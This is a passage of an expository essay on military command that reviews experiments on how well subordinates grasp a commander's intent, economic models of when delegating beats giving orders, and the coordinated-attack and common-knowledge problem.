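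After reading all the orders, an investigator wrote two surprise reports for each battalion. In one, a company could not complete its mission but could still serve the battalion commander's larger purpose. In the other, the company had finished its mission with little trouble and had to decide what to do next. The researchers judged that the written intent contained enough information to guide a response in both cases.

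The battalion commander first explained what he would expect each company commander to do. The company commanders then received the same report and thought aloud on camera. The battalion commander watched the recordings and judged whether each response matched his own. Former battalion commanders also watched and commented on the recordings as neutral observers.

Four company commanders in each of four battalions received two reports each, which gave 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged 17 of them a match, or 53 percent. The researchers then removed six of these matches. In three, the company commander had stayed where he was because he misread the information, and staying happened to be what the battalion commander wanted. In the other three, the two officers had chosen substantially different actions, but the battalion commander accepted the answer because his subordinate was "thinking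 along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34 percent of all episodes.

The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did no better. This does not fit Boyd's expectation that shared experience would produce similar mental pictures. He could reply that he meant varied practice together, which months in the same unit do not guarantee. Sixteen officers are also too few to rule out a moderate effect.

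The officers who matched their commander's intent began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to procedures and the written intent, and recognised the need to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. The Sinai campaign of 1956 illustrates why such coordination matters. The Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave his commanders great independence, and at one point an entire brigade watched while two others fought for an objective.

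Unsuccessful officers generally didn't mention the commander's intent. One wanted to move his unit when there was no time, so the enemy would have hit its flank on the way. A few would not act without more information. Others failed to work reports about enemy units into their picture of the battle, or stuck to their assigned mission when a major event on neighbouring ground threatened the whole operation.

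Several of these mistakes have little to do with understanding intent. An officer who gets the driving time wrong may know exactly what his commander wants. The 34 percent therefore reflects the officers' tactical skill as well as how the intent was written and understood, so better intent statements would correct only part of the shortfall.

The design also removed the captain's main advantage, which is that he knows about the ford at the river and the brigade commander doesn't. In the experiment both officers had the same report, so a mismatch meant divergence, the gap between what a subordinate would choose and what the commander would want if both knew the same facts. The matches therefore can't show whether a company commander on the spot would have made a better decision than his superior.

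### A match, or a choice within limits

Keith Stewart, a Canadian defence scientist, objects in a chapter of Stouffer and Farley that the battalion commanders seem to have judged each response by whether it matched the action they expected, rather than whether it fell within their intent. That intent might have allowed several actions. For example, a brigade commander who expected the captain to hold the bridge site for the engineers might be quite happy to hear about the ford.

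If Stewart is right, the three answers that were "along the right lines" may have been successes. Counting them as matches brings the total to 14, or 44 percent. Some of the 15 responses that the battalion commanders rejected may also have been within intent, but nobody asked whether they were. The true rate of acceptable answers could therefore be well above 53 percent.

The dispute is partly about what intent is for. Shattuck wanted subordinates to respond as their commander would if he could see through their eyes. This helps coordination, because neighbouring units can predict one another, but Stewart warns that it can suppress a subordinate's creativity. Armies define mission command as letting subordinates make their own choices within limits. But for a river crossing with hundreds of vehicles, a commander may also want subordinates to respond as he would.

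Whitworth and Hone (2007), in *Assessing the transmission of Commander's Intent*, proposed a tool for checking whether a commander's intent is preserved as orders pass down the chain of command. Stewart describes a version of the method that they developed with Andy Farmilo, in which a senior commander reads the orders that officers one or two levels down have written. He judges only whether those orders use the available forces to best serve his intent, and he needs no particular solution in mind. As of 2008, nobody had tested the method.

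Shattuck's sample was also small. If the 32 episodes were independent, a 95 percent confidence interval around the 34 percent figure would run from about 20 to 52 percent. But each officer supplied two episodes and each battalion eight, so they were not independent, and the real uncertainty is probably greater. All the officers came from one army in the 1990s.

No group in the experiment worked under detailed orders, and this is its most important gap for the argument about command. Without that comparison, supporters of imposed control can't treat the 34 percent figure as proof that shared intent fails. A company commander with a detailed order and a blocked mission would have had to carry on, wait, or call the battalion. Calling would have produced an almost perfect match, provided the radio worked and the answer came in time. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a group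 under detailed orders, and later researchers mostly turned to other ways of measuring agreement.

### Ranking the options

In an Australian Army experiment called Headline 2000, Peter Murphy gave brigade commanders and their subordinates one-sentence descriptions of surprise events, each with four possible reactions. Each officer independently ranked the reactions by how well they suited the commander's intent. Stewart reports that for one surprise, three subordinate commanders largely agreed with one another but disagreed with their superior, so they would have coordinated well on something the commander didn't want. The sample was too small for formal analysis.

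*A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent* (Winner, Freeman and colleagues, 2007) uses rank correlation to turn rankings into a score. Suppose the brigade commander and two captains each rank four things a company could do when it finds the bridge gone.

| Course of action | Brigade commander | Captain A | Captain B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the ford | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hold the old site for the engineers | 2 | 4 | 1 |
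| Look for another bridge | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rejoin the brigade | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Spearman's coefficient, a common form of rank correlation, squares the difference between the two ranks for each option and adds up the squares. With four options, the score is 1 minus a tenth of that sum. Identical rankings score 1 and exactly reversed rankings score −1. Captain A differs from the commander by two places on two options, so the squares add up to 8 and the score is 0.2. Captain B differs by one place on two options, so the sum is 2 and the score is 0.8.

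Captain A would go to the ford, as the commander wants, yet he has the lower score. In his experiment, Shattuck would have counted him as a match and Captain B as a mismatch. But if the ford turned out to be too deep, Captain A would take the company back to the brigade, while Captain B would already be at the old bridge site, the commander's next choice. A ranking therefore gives some idea of how a subordinate would handle another surprise.

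A disagreement about the two worst options lowers the score as much as one about the two best, although the captain will probably never choose the worst ones. With only four options, two people who rank them at random will score 0.8 or better one time in six, so researchers need many surprises before they can trust an average.

Winner and her co-authors used their measure in a simulated law enforcement task to compare two kinds of intent statement: those that prescribed the commander's preferred actions, and those that gave the values by which subordinates should prioritize actions. When the mission changed unexpectedly, the statements of values produced more agreement between commander and subordinates. For the river crossing, a statement of values might put getting vehicles across by dawn above keeping the company hidden, and both above holding any particular site. The captain could use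 this to judge a ford that nobody knew about, which a list of preferred crossing sites would not cover.

This evidence is useful because, unlike Shattuck's experiment, it compares two ways of guiding subordinates. It favours commanders who explain what they care about. But agreement about a ranking does not guarantee success in an operation, and officers at a river have less time to weigh values than people in a simulation.

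### True or false

Andrew Leggatt tested a larger group, asking more than 100 participants in a multinational exercise whether particular statements fit the commander's intent. Their headquarters were spread across several countries. According to Stewart, participants in countries where English was not the main language did worse but were no less confident. Teams closer to the commander in the organisation did better, mainly because they were better at rejecting false statements. Stewart suggests that because orders concentrate on what the commander wants, recognising what he doesn't want may depend more on implicit intent, the unspoken part.

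*Interpreting Commander's Intent* (Thomas, Pierce and colleagues, 2007) used the same technique in a peace-enforcement exercise with American and Singaporean participants. One true statement was that sharing information with aid organisations fitted the intent of avoiding civilian casualties. A false one was that the commander would welcome media credit for recapturing a naval facility. Two groups ran the exercise in turn. The first had email, text chat, a shared drive and face-to-face meetings. The second also had video conferences, internet calls, shared maps and documents that several people could edit together.

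The researchers expected the group with more tools to do better, but it did worse. They measured sensitivity, which compares how often people accept true statements with how often they accept false ones, and is zero for someone who is guessing. The group with more tools averaged 0.49, and the group with fewer averaged 1.35. For someone with no bias towards either answer, these scores correspond to getting roughly 60 percent and 75 percent of statements right. The two groups were about equally confident.

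The video conferences may not have caused the poorer result, because the groups also had different commanders and mostly different members. In the first group, 67 percent had previously served in peace or stability operations, compared with 18 percent of those who answered the question in the second. The first commander had also assigned a staff member to make sure everyone in the headquarters and brigades understood his intent, and that person did much of the work face to face. The researchers wrote some of the statements during each exercise, so one set may have been harder. Still, the result shows that a headquarters can have more ways to communicate but a poorer grasp of its commander's intent.

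In *Battle Command Teams' Workload*, Sterling and Burns studied command teams at three levels in a US Army experiment at Fort Knox. When they measured agreement between members' mental models objectively, they found it was low. None of these studies repeats Shattuck's design, but they give further reason to doubt that people share an intent merely because they have all received it.

### Back-briefs, rehearsal and training

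Armies have long had ways of checking whether subordinates understand an order. In Chief Executive's *I Don't Know What I've Said Until You Tell Me*, a former battalion commander who led 850 soldiers in Iraq describes three linked techniques. First, the commander states the intent. Then, in a confirmation brief, usually straight after the order, subordinates explain what they understand their mission and its purpose to be. Finally, in a back-brief, usually after they have had time to plan, they explain how they intend to carry it out. Units may also rehearse by walking through the operation on a map or model, so that each can see how its movements affect the others.

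These techniques catch simple misunderstandings with little effort. If the captain says he will hold the road bridge and the brigade commander meant the railway bridge, they can sort it out before dusk. Measured evidence that the techniques help when the plan breaks down is harder to find. Shattuck's company commanders had all briefed their orders back to their battalion commanders before the surprises arrived, yet only 11 of their 32 responses matched their battalion commanders' intent. The briefing clearly wasn't enough, though without a group that skipped it, nobody can tell how much it helped.

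A likely reason is that the officers had briefed back the plan, which didn't cover the surprises. The captain can correctly repeat that his company will hold the bridge so that the brigade can cross, while he and the brigade commander have quite different ideas about what he should do if there is no bridge. Shattuck and Woods suggest checking understanding with hypothetical situations. Shattuck turned this into a training method. The battalion's executive officer, its second-in-command, writes three to five surprise reports, records the commander and each subordinate reasoning through them separately, and brings them together to compare the recordings. All four battalion commanders in his experiment said taking part had been worthwhile, which is encouraging but doesn't show that their units improved.

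Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, tested a simpler version with 166 US soldiers in 49 teams. The leader used a pocket-sized folding card to describe a situation and then change it with a series of "what if" questions. The scenarios could be tactical or social, and one sample concerned a deployed soldier whose comrade had seen his wife flirting with other men at a bar. After 45 to 75 minutes of discussion, subordinates' questionnaire answers matched their leaders' more closely than before, and the teams were more cohesive. Seventy percent of participants said they had learned something about their leader's intent.

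The improvement was statistically significant, but there was no control group. The researchers had also formed some of the teams from strangers for the day, with one member acting as company commander, so almost any hour of conversation might have increased their agreement. The researchers measured agreement immediately afterwards and did not test whether the teams would handle a new surprise better.

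While designing the card, they had noticed that many commanders asked one "what if" after another without discussing why an answer did or didn't fit their intent. They added instructions to explore one question at a time and ask for the reasoning behind each answer. Captain A would have passed a quick check at the river, because his first answer was the ford. The brigade commander would have had to ask why, or what came next, to learn that he was ready to abandon the bridge site.

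## When delegating beats ordering

Even after a careful back-brief, a captain and his brigade commander will probably still disagree about something. The commander must then either make the decision himself or leave it to the captain, who may choose differently. Economists describe this as a problem between a principal, who has the right to decide, and an agent, who knows more about the situation but wants something slightly different. They usually have owners and managers in mind, but the description also fits a commander and a captain well. Because their models start from stated assumptions, economists can use them to show under what conditions delegating would work better than giving orders, but not how often those conditions hold.

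### The captain's extra kilometre

Suppose the brigade could cross anywhere along the ten kilometres of river upstream of the ruined bridge. The captain can see the mud, the current and the banks, and so knows which place is best. The brigade commander doesn't know, and considers every place equally likely. Let the ruined bridge be at 0 and the far end of the stretch at 1. The loss from crossing in the wrong place is the square of its distance from the best one, so a miss of two kilometres is four times as bad as a miss of one.

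The captain has understood the intent, but he worries more than his commander does about shellfire near the old bridge. He would always cross a little further upstream than the commander would want. That gap is the divergence, b, and a gap of one kilometre means b is 0.1.

A commander who gives an order without asking anyone should choose the middle of the river. His average squared error is then 1/12, or 0.083, the same as if he missed by 2.9 kilometres every time. If he delegates, the captain always misses by his extra kilometre, and the squared error is b², or 0.010.

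The commander could also ask for a report and then give the order, but the captain knows how his commander will use the report. If the best place is at five kilometres and the commander believes whatever he hears, the captain will report six. A commander who expects this will subtract a kilometre, so the captain will report seven, and soon the commander can learn nothing from the exact figures.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information gets through in equilibrium, a state in which neither person could do better by changing only his own behaviour. The captain reveals only which stretch of the river contains the best place. With a divergence of one kilometre there are two stretches, from zero to three kilometres and from three to ten, and the commander orders a crossing at the midpoint of the one the captain names, 1.5 or 6.5 kilometres.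 If the best place is at exactly three kilometres, the captain would like to cross at four, which is equally far from both midpoints. If the best place is lower, he prefers to name the lower stretch, and if it is higher he prefers the upper one, so he has no reason to lie.

Each stretch is longer than the one before it by 4b, and the shortest must have positive length, so N stretches are possible only if 2N(N−1)b is below 1. The commander learns most when N is the largest whole number that meets this condition. A stretch of width w contains the best place with probability w, and ordering its midpoint then gives an average loss of w²/12. Adding up w³/12 over all the stretches gives an overall average loss of 1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3. For b = 0.1, N is 2 and the loss is 0.031.

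| Method | Divergence of 1 km (b = 0.1) | Divergence of 3 km (b = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Order without a report | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Order after the captain's report | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Delegate | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Delegate with an upstream limit | 0.009 | 0.054 |

With a divergence of three kilometres, N falls to 1. The captain would say "far upstream" no matter where the best place was, so the commander learns nothing from asking him. Ordering blind is then slightly better than delegating.

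If the captain's report conveys any information, N is at least 2, so N²−1 is at least 3 and the second term of the formula alone is at least b². In this model, therefore, a commander who could learn something from the report would do better to let the captain decide. Ordering is better only when the divergence is above about 2.9 kilometres, where the report conveys nothing.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, reached this conclusion for a broader class of cases. A principal prefers delegation to communication as long as the conflict is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. If the commander already knew that the best place was within a particular two-kilometre stretch, ordering its midpoint would bring a loss of only 0.003, which is better than delegating even to a captain who would go just one kilometre too far.

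### Limits, middlemen and vetoes

Mission command does not give the captain an entirely free choice, because an intent-based order also sets limits. Suppose that the captain would go three kilometres too far, and the commander forbids any crossing more than seven kilometres upstream. If the best place is at eight, the captain would have gone to eleven but now stops at seven, one kilometre short. The limit reduces the average loss from delegating from 0.090 to 0.054, well below the loss from ordering. The best limit lies b short of the far end, and the average loss is then b² − 4b³/3. This stays below 1/12, the loss from ordering, until the divergence reaches five kilometres, half the length of the river. So in this example, a good limit makes it worthwhile to delegate to a captain whom the commander could not otherwise trust with the decision.

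A veto is less useful. Dessein found that keeping one typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is probably because a captain who expects a veto will propose whatever he thinks will pass, so the commander learns less about the river. A limit he knows in advance doesn't give him this reason to hide information.

Dessein also identified cases in which the principal should hand the decision to an intermediary, who at the river could be the battalion commander. Suppose that the captain would go three kilometres too far and the battalion commander 1.5. The captain and the battalion commander agree closely enough for the captain's report to be useful, and the battalion commander agrees with the brigade commander closely enough not to misuse it. The loss is about 0.066, which is lower than if brigade gives the order or leaves the decision entirely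 to the captain. But if the captain would go only one kilometre too far and the battalion commander half that, the loss is 0.018 when the decision goes through battalion and 0.010 when it is delegated directly to the captain. An extra level of command can therefore help when the top and bottom disagree badly, but it makes the outcome worse when they mostly agree.

### How far the result can stretch

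The argument for delegation depends on the decision being able to take any value along a line. *Accept or reject* finds that, for a yes-or-no decision, an informative recommendation leads to the same outcome as delegation when the principal is uninformed. The captain's original choice, between moving to the ford and staying at the bridge, was close to this. If he recommends the ford and the brigade commander knows nothing about it, the commander has no better option than to agree. The captain therefore loses little except time by following the U.S. Army's advice to call first if there is time.

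Commanders can also gain by controlling what subordinates know. *Informational control and organizational design* reverses Dessein's result for a principal who can restrict the precision of the expert's information. The river example shows how this could happen. Suppose the captain can find out only which of five equal stretches contains the best place, and the commander will order a crossing in the middle of the stretch he names. The captain would like to cross one kilometre further upstream. Naming the next stretch would move the crossing two kilometres, which is no better for him, so he has no reason to lie. The average loss is then 0.003, a third of the loss from delegating to a captain who sees everything. A headquarters can limit how much of a drone's video it sends a captain, though not what he sees for himself at the riverbank.

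The loss from communication could be even lower than the 0.031 in the table. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) proved that a small amount of random error in the messages can make both people better off for almost every size of divergence. They trace the idea to the economist Roger Myerson's example of a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in only one of two situations. If none arrives, the receiver can't tell whether the sender kept it or it got lost, and this doubt makes an informative message possible where a perfectly reliable pigeon would have failed. This result is not a good reason to give a brigade unreliable radios, because the benefit depends on both sides knowing the error rate and responding to it exactly.

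Communication can also do worse than the table suggests. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) describes a trap in which the principal ignores the agent because the agent is uninformed, and the agent stays uninformed because the principal ignores him. Neither can escape by changing only his own behaviour. A brigade commander and a captain could fall into this trap. Delegation avoids it because it has only one equilibrium.

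### Formal and real authority

The captain in the river model knows the best place from the start. In real operations he may have to send a patrol to look for it, and whether he bothers can depend on who will decide.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. When an uninformed brigade commander approves a captain's recommendation because any change would probably make it worse, the captain has real authority, even though the commander has the formal authority to overrule it.

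In their model, both people have to work to learn what the options are worth, and either may fail. If the commander keeps formal authority and his own search succeeds, he picks the option he likes best, whatever the captain prefers. The captain's search then matters only when the commander's fails, so the captain has less reason to search the more the commander does.

Some invented figures show the trade-off. Suppose the commander's favourite crossing is worth 1 to him, the captain's favourite is worth 0.8 to him on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the commander keeps authority, his staff find his favourite half the time, and when they fail, the captain finds his own 40 percent of the time. The expected value to the commander is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.66. If he delegates and everyone searches as hard as before, he gets 0.4 × 0.8 from the captain's choices and 0.6 × 0.5 from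 the staff's advice when the captain finds nothing, which total only 0.62. But suppose the captain, knowing that nobody can overrule him, now succeeds 80 percent of the time, while the staff search less and succeed 30 percent of the time. The total rises to 0.70. In this model, delegation is better for the commander only if it makes the captain search hard enough to outweigh the loss of control.

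With better surveillance, a headquarters that can easily look at every riverbank will make fewer bad decisions from ignorance, but its captains may stop looking. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a superior can benefit from having too many subordinates to follow closely, because the subordinates then show more initiative, although the superior will also approve some poor choices. They also note that checking has the opposite effect when the superior and subordinate both know in advance what counts as misbehaviour.

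Their argument also gives some support to detailed command. A principal should keep the decisions she understands well, since the agent's initiative adds little there. She should also be slow to delegate choices that strongly affect other parts of the organisation, such as the site of a brigade's crossing, because the agent's favourite option is then likely to be bad for everyone else. Aghion and Tirole think that corporate practice broadly fits these predictions, but admit that conclusive evidence would require more thorough studies.

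Authority also affects what subordinates are willing to report. In the model, an agent who can decide for himself always gains when the principal is better informed, because he can use the principal's advice whenever his own search fails. But a subordinate who expects to be overruled may prefer to keep his superior uninformed. A captain who thinks the brigade will order him to stay at the bridge has a reason to send a vague report about the ford.

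The opposite can happen when the subordinate chooses what to investigate. According to *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert with the power to decide learns which action is best for himself and takes it, but if he has to persuade somebody else, he may do better to collect information equally useful to both. For example, a captain who had to justify the ford to brigade might check the road beyond it as well as the cover beside it.

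Commanders can choose arrangements between full control and full delegation. In what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the agent goes ahead without prior approval and the principal can stop him later, though stopping him causes some loss. If recalling the company from the ford would delay the crossing by an hour, the brigade commander will accept a slightly worse site, but he will still stop his troops from driving through a village under truce. The captain has more reason to take initiative than if he needed permission, and the commander can still prevent some disasters.

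A commander may also share control of related decisions with a subordinate. Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, shows that letting the subordinate control one of two complementary activities can improve the subordinate's reports enough to make up for the commander's loss of control. If the activities are substitutes, sharing control makes the reports worse.

People may not delegate even when it would benefit them. Dessein and Holden (2021) review experiments in which participants gave up expected earnings to keep the right to decide, apparently because they valued the right itself. A commander with the same preference could insist on choosing where a unit crosses a river and believe that the operation required it.

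### Misreading, training and sensors

In economists' models, the agent usually understands what the principal wants but prefers something else. A loyal captain may instead misread the intent, as many of Shattuck's officers seem to have done. A simple extension of the river model can include both problems, though it is an illustration and not a published result.

Suppose the commander's estimate of the best place on the river has an error variance of s², the average squared distance between his estimate and the best place. Suppose also that the captain's misreading of the intent shifts his choice upstream or downstream at random, with variance m². The average squared error is then s² if the commander orders and b² + m² if he delegates, so he should delegate when b² + m² is less than s².

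Suppose the captain's divergence is one kilometre and his misreading is typically 1.5 kilometres. The squares are 1 and 2.25, which add up to 3.25, the square of about 1.8, so the commander should delegate if his own estimate of the best place is typically off by more than 1.8 kilometres. If he knows only that the best place is somewhere along the river, his typical error is 2.9 kilometres and he should delegate. If a drone reduces that error to one kilometre, he should give the order himself.

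A purpose the captain really shares reduces b. Training together and asking "what if" questions reduce m by teaching him what his commander's words imply. Sensors reduce s, but this strengthens the case for ordering only if the commander gains more from them than the captain does. The calculation assumes that the captain sees the river perfectly. If darkness limits his view, his own error variance also belongs on the delegation side, and a night-vision sight for him could be a better purchase than another screen at headquarters.

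Because the distances are squared, it also matters more to reduce the larger one. If the captain's disagreement is worth one kilometre and his misreading three, the total is 10. Persuading him to share the commander's priorities completely would reduce it to 9, while halving his misreading would reduce it to 3.25. A commander who responds to every bad decision with a talk about loyalty may therefore be addressing the smaller problem.

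Nobody can simply take m from Shattuck's experiment, because he counted matches and did not measure how far off the other responses were.

### Two companies with the same aim

Under this rule, if b and m were both zero, the commander would delegate unless he saw the river perfectly. But the rule covers only one captain making one decision. With two captains, even complete agreement about aims doesn't remove the case for control.

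Suppose two companies will cross the river at different sites and cannot communicate with each other. Because of enemy patrols, the best time to cross at each site is either 11 p.m. or 1 a.m. The two times are equally likely, and conditions at one site reveal nothing about the other. Each company's loss is the square of the number of hours between its crossing and its own best time. The force also loses c times the square of the number of hours between the two crossings, because an enemy can deal one by one with crossings that happen at different times. Both captains want to minimize the total loss.

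If c is 1, each captain acting alone does best to move halfway towards midnight, so he crosses at 11:30 or 12:30. Half the time the companies have different best times, so they cross an hour apart and the total cost is 1.5. The rest of the time they have the same best time and the cost is 0.5. That 0.5 is wasted, because each captain gave up half an hour to coordinate when the companies would have crossed together anyway, though neither captain could know it. The average cost is 1.

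A headquarters that knew the conditions at both places would do better. If both companies had the same best time, it would send them both then, at no cost. If the times differed, it would order crossings at 11:40 and 12:20, for a cost of 1.33. The average cost is 0.67. Headquarters does better only because it sees both crossings together, since its aims are no better than the captains' and it can't see either crossing better than the captain who is there.

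In general, two companies that act on local knowledge alone lose 2c/(1+c). The variance of the best time at each crossing is 1, so let s² be the part of this variance that headquarters can't resolve, from 0 if it knows everything to 1 if it knows nothing. Headquarters then loses 2s² + 2(1−s²)c/(1+2c) if it gives the orders. Setting the two losses equal shows that ordering does better than delegating when s² is less than (c/(1+c))². For c = 1 the threshold is 0.25, so in this example headquarters needs to be right about each company's best time at least 93 percent of the time. For c = 3 the threshold is about 0.56, and headquarters needs to be right only 83 percent of the time. The more harm a mismatch does, the poorer headquarters' information can be before delegating becomes better.

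This kind of model belongs to team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner set out in 1972. Team theorists assume that everyone in an organisation wants the same result, that information is scattered among them, and that communicating or processing it takes time and resources. The first assumption is close to the advocates' ideal of shared intent, and it lets the theorists concentrate on who should know what and who should decide.

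The centre's advantage in the example depends heavily on the companies not communicating with each other. If the captains could tell each other everything, they would choose the same times as a fully informed headquarters. The comparison becomes harder if they can talk but each cares more about his own company.

Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, studied this case in a firm with two divisions. Each division's manager knows his own local conditions and wants to adapt to them, but he also loses if the two divisions' decisions differ. Each manager gives extra weight to his own division and can exaggerate its conditions. The managers either report to a neutral headquarters that makes both decisions, or talk to each other and then decide separately.

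In 1923 Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, set up a committee in which engineers from different divisions exchanged ideas, while each division's manager kept his authority. Alonso and colleagues contrast Sloan's management with the business historian Alfred Chandler's argument that a company without a managerial hierarchy could not provide administrative coordination. Chandler's argument seems to fit the natural expectation that central control works better once coordination matters enough.

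Their model shows how Sloan's approach can work. As coordination becomes more important, headquarters relies less on each manager's account of local conditions and imposes more of a compromise. The managers expect this and exaggerate more. Managers who talk to each other have less need to exaggerate as coordination becomes more important, because each is more willing to adjust to the other. Suppose each manager gives his own division 60 percent of the weight. If a mismatch between the divisions costs each division as much as an equally large failure to adapt to its own conditions, reports to headquarters leave about 3.6 percent of the original uncertainty unresolved, and talk between managers leaves 6.4 percent. If the mismatch costs ten times as much, the figures are about 5.0 and 5.4 percent, so headquarters loses most of its information advantage.

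Alonso and colleagues model a firm in which headquarters always coordinates better and the divisions always adapt better to local conditions. They prove that decentralisation performs better, however important coordination is, when each manager gives his own division more than half but less than 17/28 (about 61 percent) of the weight. Centralisation performs better only if coordination matters enough and managers favour their own divisions strongly enough.

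This weakens one common argument for imposed control, because a need for synchronisation does not justify it by itself if units share most of their aims and can talk to each other. But the model has only two divisions. If forty units had to cross the river, they would form 780 possible pairs, compared with only forty links to a central headquarters. Direct communication that works for two divisions could become unworkable long before every unit knew what all the others were doing.

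The result also assumes that headquarters can't commit in advance to how it will use reports. Alonso and colleagues point out that in standard models where it can, a centralised organisation never does worse than a decentralised one. The brigade commander could, for example, promise to order whatever crossing the captain recommends within seven kilometres. This would give the same result as delegating with that limit, though the commander would still formally give every order. The captain has to believe that the commander will keep the promise even when he dislikes the recommendation, and their repeated dealings can help with that.

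### Time, danger, learning and the enemy

In the river model, reports and orders arrive instantly, so the 0.031 for ordering after a report leaves out the eighty minutes the original captain would have spent waiting for an answer. The economists Aghion and Tirole show that urgency gives a subordinate more real authority because the superior has less time to investigate. But they are mainly concerned with how urgency changes incentives, and a model of a crossing would also have to include what the enemy does during the delay.

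Squared distance is a poor measure of danger because it penalises misses upstream and downstream equally, and every small miss only slightly. At a real river, moving a crossing by a hundred metres could put it in a minefield. Danger may also change how far the captain's preference diverges from the commander's. A captain who agreed with his commander in the afternoon may want to cross much further upstream after an hour under shellfire.

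The basic models also assume that the principal knows how far the agent's preferences differ from his own. A commander would have to learn this by watching what the captain does when free to choose, which he can't do if he always gives the orders himself. Even if delegating leads to a worse result tonight, what he learns may help him in the next operation, a benefit that a model of a single decision leaves out.

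These models also include no enemy trying to defeat the brigade. The best crossing is equally likely to be anywhere because its location is set by chance. An enemy who learned that the captain always went one kilometre too far would put machine guns there. If headquarters always ordered a crossing at the midpoint, the brigade would be even easier to ambush.

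## Acting together when messages fail

The two companies in the crossing example did worse because neither captain could tell the other when he would cross. If a task fails unless both captains act, no number of confirmations over a radio that works only some of the time can make them certain of acting together, though being able to repeat and confirm messages ought to help.

### Two generals

The computer scientist Jim Gray formalised the coordinated attack problem in 1978. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions camped on hilltops above a valley that the enemy holds. They will win if they attack together, but the enemy will defeat either division if it attacks alone. The generals have made no plan, and neither will attack unless he is sure the other will. They can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour to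 cross the valley and may not survive.

Suppose General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn, and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, and he knows B will stay put if it didn't, so he waits for a reply. B's reply arrives too, but B doesn't know that, and he knows A won't move without it, so he waits for A to confirm that he received it. Once A sends that confirmation, he can't tell whether it arrived. They could exchange messages all night, with every one arriving, and neither general could attack.

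A cleverer exchange of messages would not help. Suppose some number of delivered messages is enough, and take the smallest such number. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it has arrived. He attacks only if he is sure the other general will too, so the other general must attack even if that message gets lost. One fewer message would therefore have been enough, which is a contradiction. The smallest number can't be zero either, because B would then know nothing about the attack.

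The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level to this series, so the generals never complete it. Halpern and Moses proved that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge, and that unreliable messages can't make a fact common knowledge unless it would have been common knowledge if no messages had arrived. With a shared clock, however, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.

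Letting the generals attack at different times doesn't solve the problem, because no exchange of messages can guarantee that if one attacks, the other ever will. Even reliable messengers may not be enough if the generals have no shared clock. If a message may arrive either at once or ten minutes later, each further level of knowledge about what the other general knows requires another ten-minute wait. Synchronised watches solve this if the sender writes the time on his message.

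### Accepting some risk

Real generals don't demand certainty. How far they can reduce the risk of acting alone depends on why messages go missing.

Coordination is hardest when an enemy chooses which messages to stop. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) examines Varghese and Lynch's method for this case. Two generals exchange messages for R rounds. One secretly draws a number from 1 to R and includes it in his messages, which the enemy can't read. Each general counts how many levels of confirmation have built up, and attacks if his count has reached the secret number. The two counts never differ by more than one, so the generals act differently only if the secret number equals the higher count, a chance of at most 1 in R. The risk is therefore at most 10 percent with ten rounds and 1 percent with a hundred. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved that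 no method can guarantee a lower risk if it must also produce an attack whenever every message arrives.

If messages are lost only by accident, a single message that arrives 99 times in 100 gives the generals a 99 percent chance of attacking together. But Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that adding confirmations can stop them from attacking together even then.

*Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) retells his game with generals. Only general A knows whether the enemy is unprepared. If it is, he sends a message, and confirmations go back and forth until one gets lost. Each general then decides for himself whether to attack. Suppose a general loses ten times as much from a failed attack as he gains from a victory. If the enemy is unprepared, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

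| | B attacks | B stays |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | 1, 1 | −10, 0 |
| A stays | 0, −10 | 0, 0 |

Any general who attacks when the enemy is prepared gets −10. Suppose the enemy is prepared 5 percent of the time and 1 percent of messages get lost.

If B hears nothing, there is an 84 percent chance that the enemy is prepared, so he stays. If A sends a message and hears nothing back, either his message or B's reply was lost. His message is slightly more likely to be the lost one, because B replies only if it arrives. A therefore thinks it just over 50 percent likely that B has heard nothing and will stay. Attacking is worth about −4.5 to A at best and staying is worth 0, so he stays too.

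Suppose B received the first message but got no answer to his reply. By the same reasoning, A probably never got the reply and will stay, so B stays. The same argument applies to every longer exchange, so neither general attacks however many messages arrive. An extra confirmation only changes which general sent the last message and got no answer.

Morris and Shin's remedy is to send fewer messages. If A sends one message and expects no reply, he learns nothing from silence. He is 99 percent sure that B will attack, so attacking is worth 0.89 to him. This works as long as the proportion of lost messages is below 1/(M+1), where M is the harm from failure divided by the value of victory. Here the limit is one in eleven.

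Shared aims also help. Suppose that when one general attacks alone, the one who stays behind counts the loss as his own, so both get −10. If B will attack after receiving a single message, A can expect about −4.5 from attacking without a reply and −5.0 from staying. He attacks, although he has the same information as when he stayed. This is a precise version of the claim that shared intent can replace messages. But Morris and Shin find that generals with different interests can also coordinate if they reliably follow battle orders fixed in advance, so the result supports detailed command as well. Even with shared aims, staying is a stable choice if each general expects the other to stay, so they need some reason to expect an attack.

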